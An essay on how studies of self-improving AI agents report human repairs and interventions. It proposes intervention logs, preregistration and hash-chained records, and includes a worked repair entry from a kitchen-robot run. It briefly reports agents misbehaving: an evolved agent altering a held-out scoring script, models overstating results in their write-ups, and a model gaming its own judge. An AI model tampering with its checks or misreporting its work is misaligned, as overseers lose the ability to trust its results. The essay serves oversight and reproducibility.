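None of the 30 items records whether people intervened in a run. The closest item covers whether the evaluator changed during the run, with "changed by humans" as a possible answer. The two coders agreed on this item for 73% of the studies, with a kappa of only 0.20. It also would not record whether people switched to a new model, gave a hint or restarted the run.

Chen and colleagues sort studies into five tiers of evidence, from E0 to E4, by the tests each study reports. Wang's kitchen-robot study reaches E3, the DGM E2 and SICA E1. The tiers are meant to describe test designs, so the number of repairs, 113 in Wang's study, doesn't affect a study's tier. Readers therefore can't use the census to find out how many of the 114 loops ran without human help.

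The reporting standard lists human repairs among the things to report "when relevant". Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues ask authors who change an evaluator or a test to record what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference. They also ask authors to record harness repairs there, and they count human work as part of the cost of a run.

If studies only have to report repairs "when relevant", readers of a paper that doesn't mention any can't tell whether there were none or whether the authors thought them too minor to include. Asking every study to state the number of repairs, even when it is zero, would fix this with almost no extra work.

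### What three teams released

The DGM, SICA and the kitchen robot are among the better documented runs, and each team published something that the others didn't.

| | DGM | SICA | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Released, with material from the experiments | Released | No release announced |
| Instructions to the agents | Full diagnosis prompts in the paper | In the released code | A description, but not the text |
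| The agents' changes | Lineage of the best agent, with examples | Short descriptions of 14 changes | Accepted and rejected attempts for every round |
| Human changes during the run | None in the evaluation of changes, by the team's account | No list | 118 short descriptions, by round |
| Other runs | A mention of preliminary runs | No list | No list |

An outsider with enough money could rerun the DGM but would learn little about how its prompts came about. The kitchen run has a history that is easy to follow, but nobody outside can repeat it.

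Earlier versions of prompts are the detail that studies most often leave out. The DGM's Polyglot prompt seems to contain a warning drawn from an earlier failure, but the repository doesn't show when the warning was added. Wang doesn't print the two paragraphs that may have changed how often the kitchen agents made edits, so another researcher would have to guess the wording to test whether they had that effect.

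Short descriptions also leave out too much. Some entries in the kitchen record, such as "elitism seeding" and "truthful ledger", make sense mainly to someone who worked on the project. Wang says the agents were the first to diagnose several of the harness faults, but the round-by-round list doesn't mark which ones, even though this affects who deserves credit for each repair.

One entry could change how a reader interprets earlier test results. After round 73, the list includes "agent container isolation". According to a separate table, the agents could not see the run's files or the held-out task from round 74 on, which suggests that the separation was weaker before then. According to the main text, the proposer never saw the held-out task. That may be true, but a reader would need the access logs to be sure.

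If a company withdraws a commercial model, old code that relies on it can no longer be rerun with the same model. Stored model outputs are then the only way to check what the agent did.

### Criteria for a self-designing system

In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) propose four criteria for deciding whether a published system really redesigns itself. The system must have a target that people can inspect, an AI-driven process must propose changes to that target, test feedback must influence which versions are kept, and later rounds must be able to build on those versions. They judge that the DGM fully meets all four criteria and that STOP fully meets only some.

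These criteria help separate self-modification from ordinary tuning, but they are less useful for judging how much human help a system had. Although the second criterion excludes changes that people write to the target itself, a system would still pass if a person rewrote its evaluator every day.

Li and colleagues also divide the DGM's work between people and AI. They attribute the seed agent, tools, benchmarks, selection rule and safety measures to people, and inspecting the logs, proposing changes and editing the code to the parent agents. But in the published runs, o1 inspected the logs and proposed the changes. Li and colleagues credited the evolving agents with a step they did not perform, even though the DGM paper is well documented. A short table in that paper showing who did what would have made this mistake less likely.

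Their advice for future studies goes further than their criteria. They ask for machine-readable lineage data, the exact code changes in each generation, test records, and the modifications that failed. Other researchers could then study how a run developed without having to infer it from the final score.

### What a sufficient record contains

A study's disclosure should start with the seed agent and every prompt, exactly as they were when the run began. It should also include their earlier versions, each with a date and a sentence explaining why someone changed it.

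The team also writes down before the run which interventions it will allow. Wang's rule banned human-written skills, task programs and code connecting a model to the robot. It was clear and apparently easy to follow, but it did not limit changes to the evaluator, the tests or the agents' memory. A tighter rule might allow restarts at any time, allow a change to the evaluator only if the team rescores earlier results, and treat a new task or a new model as the start of a new phase.

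Researchers should record every intervention during the run in a time-stamped entry, including what prompted it, exactly what changed, who noticed the problem, who proposed the solution and which rounds it could affect. The entry should credit agents as well as people, because an agent that correctly diagnoses a broken test has contributed even if a person has to fix the test.

The team also lists every run it starts, including the ones that crash or that somebody stops. Programmers start dozens of short trials while debugging, so the team needs to define which runs count. One workable rule is to count any run that scores a variant on the real tasks. To keep trials apart from results, MetaAI-Mini, a small test protocol that Li and colleagues released, labels each new row of data "mock" or "api", and its plotting script leaves out mock rows by default. Li and colleagues had not yet done a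 real run, so their paper contains no performance curve.

Finally, the record should include the discarded variants and their scores. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues needed their archives, including the discarded programs, to show that choosing by old scores had missed correct programs. They repeated the exercise with 24 archives for Casbin, an open-source system for managing permissions. Choosing by the old scores left an unsafe program in use in 12 of them, while retesting the stored programs led to a correct one every time.

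A program can collect much of this automatically. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design called ActiveGraph in which the agent's rules are part of its log, so any change to them is recorded as an event. A researcher can replay a run up to a given change, make a copy without the change, and compare what follows. The copy reuses stored results for the shared part, so the early rounds don't have to be run again. The paper does not test a self-improving agent, and the log would not record a person editing a test outside it. For runs like Wang's, the harness would have to be in the log too.

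### One repair written out in full

The repair after round 24 of the kitchen run shows what an entry could look like. The evaluator had been misjudging whether the robot had found a region such as the top shelf. Everything in this entry comes from Wang's text and tables, except the judgement about which rounds were affected.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | After round 24; no date published |
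| Part altered | The evaluator for finding a region |
| Trigger | It did not match "refrigerator" with "fridge", and it accepted a point on the front lip of the lower shelf as the top shelf |
| Change | Corrected word matching, and a three-dimensional check that the point lies inside the region |
| Who noticed the fault | Not published |
| Who made the change | A person, as the run's rule required |
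| Effect expected in advance | Not published |
| Rounds affected | All rounds from 25 on; verdicts on regions in rounds 1–24 are also in doubt |
| Effect observed | The diagnosis "fixture not matched" disappeared, and "wrong region" became the usual one from round 27 |
| Treatment of old results | After round 27, a further repair limited the use of attempts judged by an earlier evaluator |

Before the repair, "fixture not matched" was among the problems in 11 of the 12 rounds from 13 to 24, and afterwards that diagnosis never appeared again. The agents were now told that they had the right piece of furniture but the wrong part of it, and in round 36 they produced a top-shelf fix that passed every test. The top-shelf problem later returned when the programs and camera positions changed.

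Writing the entry out also raises the question, which the original list doesn't, of whether two region-finding changes by the agents would pass the corrected test. They were accepted in rounds 10 and 20, while the faulty evaluator was still in use. Someone should check this, because both changes count towards the run's 57.

Three of the ten fields are partly or wholly blank, even though this is one of the best-documented repairs in one of the best-documented runs. The missing prediction matters most. If the person making the repair had written "the agents should now separate the shelves within five rounds", a reader could judge whether the repair worked as intended or the agents' progress came from something else.

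### Guarding the record against later editing

Registering the plan beforehand makes it harder for a team to tidy up its account of the study once it knows the results, as people naturally do. The team deposits its seed agent, prompts, tasks, acceptance rule, number of rounds and main measure of success somewhere it can't change them unnoticed. It can still depart from the plan, but readers will know that it did.

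Some teams already fix parts of their study design in advance. Before running a pilot for their tests of new permission rules, Zhang and colleagues settled the rules, the point at which they would apply and the strategies they would compare. Chen and colleagues mention MedForge-RSI, a system for detecting faked medical images. Its developers registered their configurations in advance and found that the best single result often failed to repeat with other random seeds. Without that commitment, it would have been tempting to publish only the best result.

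Mao and Zou (2026), in *Pre-Registered Genesis Accounting for Recursive Self-Improvement*, wrote their criteria for deciding who invented what into the code before counting anything. Their system searches for formulas that fit physical measurements. They count the structures it builds from its designers' vocabulary separately from the new operators it adds to that vocabulary. The count of structures stood at 284 when the system added its first operator.

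A new operator qualifies only if its fit to held-out data scores at least 0.999 out of 1 and no standard operator can reach that score. The first to pass was 1/n², which describes the energy levels of hydrogen. It scored 1.000, while the best standard operator scored −0.546.

An audit then found that the team had calculated n from the law the system was supposed to discover, which guaranteed a perfect fit. Mao and Zou took n from independent labels instead, and the result still held. Preregistration had kept them from moving the threshold, but it could not reveal that their data were circular.

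They also report the human work that neither count includes. A person started each successful search by hand, people chose the basic operations, and whoever picked the data sets knew the textbook answer. When a program picked the data instead, the system found nothing new in 34 pairs of variables. So a registered count can be accurate and still leave out much of what people did.

A date in a team's own code repository is weak proof of registration, since the team can rewrite the repository. Hashes solve most of that problem. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and there is no practical way to make another file with the same one. A log can chain its entries together:

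code for this entry = hash(text of this entry + code for the previous entry)

If someone rewrites entry 40 of the log, its code and every later code change. A team that sends its latest code to a journal or a public time-stamping service each week therefore can't alter older entries undetected. The codes reveal nothing about the entries' contents, so the log can stay private until publication.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes a signed log of self-modifications that a system can add to but not alter. The log is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A web browser receives each certificate and can reject one that is missing from the logs. But no outsider sees a researcher repair a test, and if the repair is never recorded, the log's hashes can't reveal the omission.

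Many omissions would be caught if a program hashed all the files that people control, such as the prompts, tests and settings, at the start of each round and logged the result. If the hash changes between two rounds and no log entry explains it, somebody made an undeclared change. Announcing each run before it starts would stop a team from doing five runs and reporting only one.

These measures mainly protect against people forgetting details or tidying up the record, which are probably far more common than deliberate cheating. A determined cheat could still tamper with the hashing program. The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it. Chen and colleagues report that an evolved agent in the AIDE² experiments altered a script that scored held-out tasks.

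### Borrowing from mathematics and self-driving cars

Researchers in other fields have also had to report how much people helped a machine. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed human–AI interaction cards for mathematics. Each card accompanies a result and describes the main exchanges between the people and the AI system, so that readers can see who contributed the important ideas.

The format is short and easy to read, and an agent study could use something similar as a summary. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing where it came from, so the card only helps to assign credit. But to check a claim that an agent improved itself, the reader also has to check the history, and a selection of the main exchanges isn't enough. The authors choose which exchanges count as main ones, and in the kitchen run some of the most important human contributions were numbers in an evaluator,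 not exchanges.

California made companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads report each year how far their cars drove and each time the car or its test driver switched off the automation because of a fault or for safety. The reports included the cause and whether the car or the driver acted. Two features are worth copying in studies of self-modifying agents. Every company that tested had to report, even if its results were poor, and the mileage let readers calculate how often the automation was switched off per mile.

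But the resulting rate was a poor measure of how good a car was. A company could lower it by choosing easier roads, and had some discretion over which events to count as required for safety. A public ranking may also encourage drivers to wait longer before taking over. Similar problems would arise if people ranked agents by interventions per round. A team could combine ten repairs into one, or leave a broken test alone because fixing it would raise the rate.

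Rounds are also less comparable than miles. One round of the kitchen run took between one and three hours, and sometimes several more when the agents were researching models. A driver's takeover normally ends within minutes, while a repair to an evaluator affects every later round. A log is therefore better for explaining a particular run than for comparing systems.

### Cost, secrecy and clutter

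Keeping such a record takes little time compared with the run itself. At ten minutes each, writing up the 113 kitchen repairs would have taken about 19 hours over several weeks of operation. A program can fill in the time, the round and the changed files, so a person only has to write the reasons. Repeating a run, however, is expensive. Chen and colleagues accept that some teams can't afford to do it, and ask them to limit their claims to the one run they have.

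A company that wants to keep its prompts as trade secrets can still publish the number of interventions, what kind of thing each one changed, the rounds affected and the file hashes, and let an auditor read the rest in confidence. If it won't do that, it can still claim that its final agent is better and invite others to test it, but it shouldn't expect anyone to accept that the agent improved without human help.

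About a quarter of the kitchen run's log entries concern equipment, which makes the important repairs harder to find. Sorting entries by what they alter solves most of this problem, and routine restarts can go in a single automatically generated list.

A study should at least mention changes that look trivial, because they can still affect the results. For example, "agent container isolation" sounds like routine maintenance, but it affects how far a reader can trust the held-out task. Wang's summary of the run's phases also mentions a move to a new machine between rounds 111 and 118, which isn't listed as a numbered repair. The move probably had no effect, but the harness limited how long a program could run, so a faster or slower computer could have changed which attempts finished.

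### Agents' accounts of their own work

Researchers should be cautious about letting the agent keep the log, even though this is convenient, because the agent may overstate its results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

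Agents can also be too lenient when they check their own work. Chen and colleagues cite RSIAgent, whose internal verifier passed work that failed under the official marking scheme. In a milder example from their own census, the AI assistant had no stake in the answers but still got about a fifth of the codes in the checked sample wrong. These errors are also a reason to publish records in fixed fields that need no interpretation.

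An agent's account is worth keeping if readers can tell it apart from the evidence. The exact code change, the commands and the test output should come directly from the software that ran them. The agent's explanation can go next to them under its own label. Readers can then see, for example, that an agent wrote "this fix solves the search problem" when the test output showed one success in 12.

Researchers' accounts of their own involvement should also be backed by records made at the time. A researcher who has spent weeks on a run may remember a repair as smaller than it was, or wrongly remember having an idea before the agent did. A log entry written on the day, with the agent's messages attached, is much better evidence than a recollection written for the paper.

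### Claims about a whole company

AI companies now make similar claims about their own research, and these are harder to check than a claim about one run. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

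A rater that always overestimates Claude's role by the same factor can't explain a rise of that size. If it credited Claude with leading twice as much work as Claude really led, the true figures would be about 13% in August and under 0.5% in February, which is still a very large increase. It would be a bigger problem if the rater's overestimate grew between the two months. That could happen if the company changed the model doing the rating, or if Claude got better at writing reports that make it appear to have led the work.

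Chen and colleagues give a formula for this type of error:

measured gain = true gain + (share of the bias that the second judge has in common with the first × growth in that bias)

They had in mind a loop that selects its changes with one judge and checks the result with another. If the first judge's overrating grows by six points during the run and the second judge shares half of that increase, the check overstates the gain by three points. They also cite an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%, and judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the wrong answers. The experiment shows that a second AI judge is not always an independent check, though nothing suggests that Anthropic's estimate is off by nearly as much as that pass rate.

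To check the 26% estimate, an outsider would need to know what "led" means, whether the estimate counts tasks, hours or something else, what instructions the rating models received, and whether the same model rated both months. Human raters could then rate a random sample of the work. With 200 items, an estimate of 26% would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to show whether the models' ratings are roughly right.

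Even a perfectly accurate 26% would not show how much faster the research goes, because Claude might lead many projects that people would have finished just as quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as feedback loops, in which better AI speeds up research and research makes better AI. The outcome depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before it. Suppose 1% better AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. A 1% improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of only 0.4%, and the effect dies away. The paper's rough calculation with existing data suggests that current loops are too weak to keep accelerating by themselves, although they seem to be getting stronger.

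Cunningham and colleagues list quantities that AI companies could measure and realistically publish. Intervention logs for a random sample of Claude-led projects would be a useful addition to that list. Readers could then see what the supervisors did, which could range from approving a finished result to supplying the idea that made it work.
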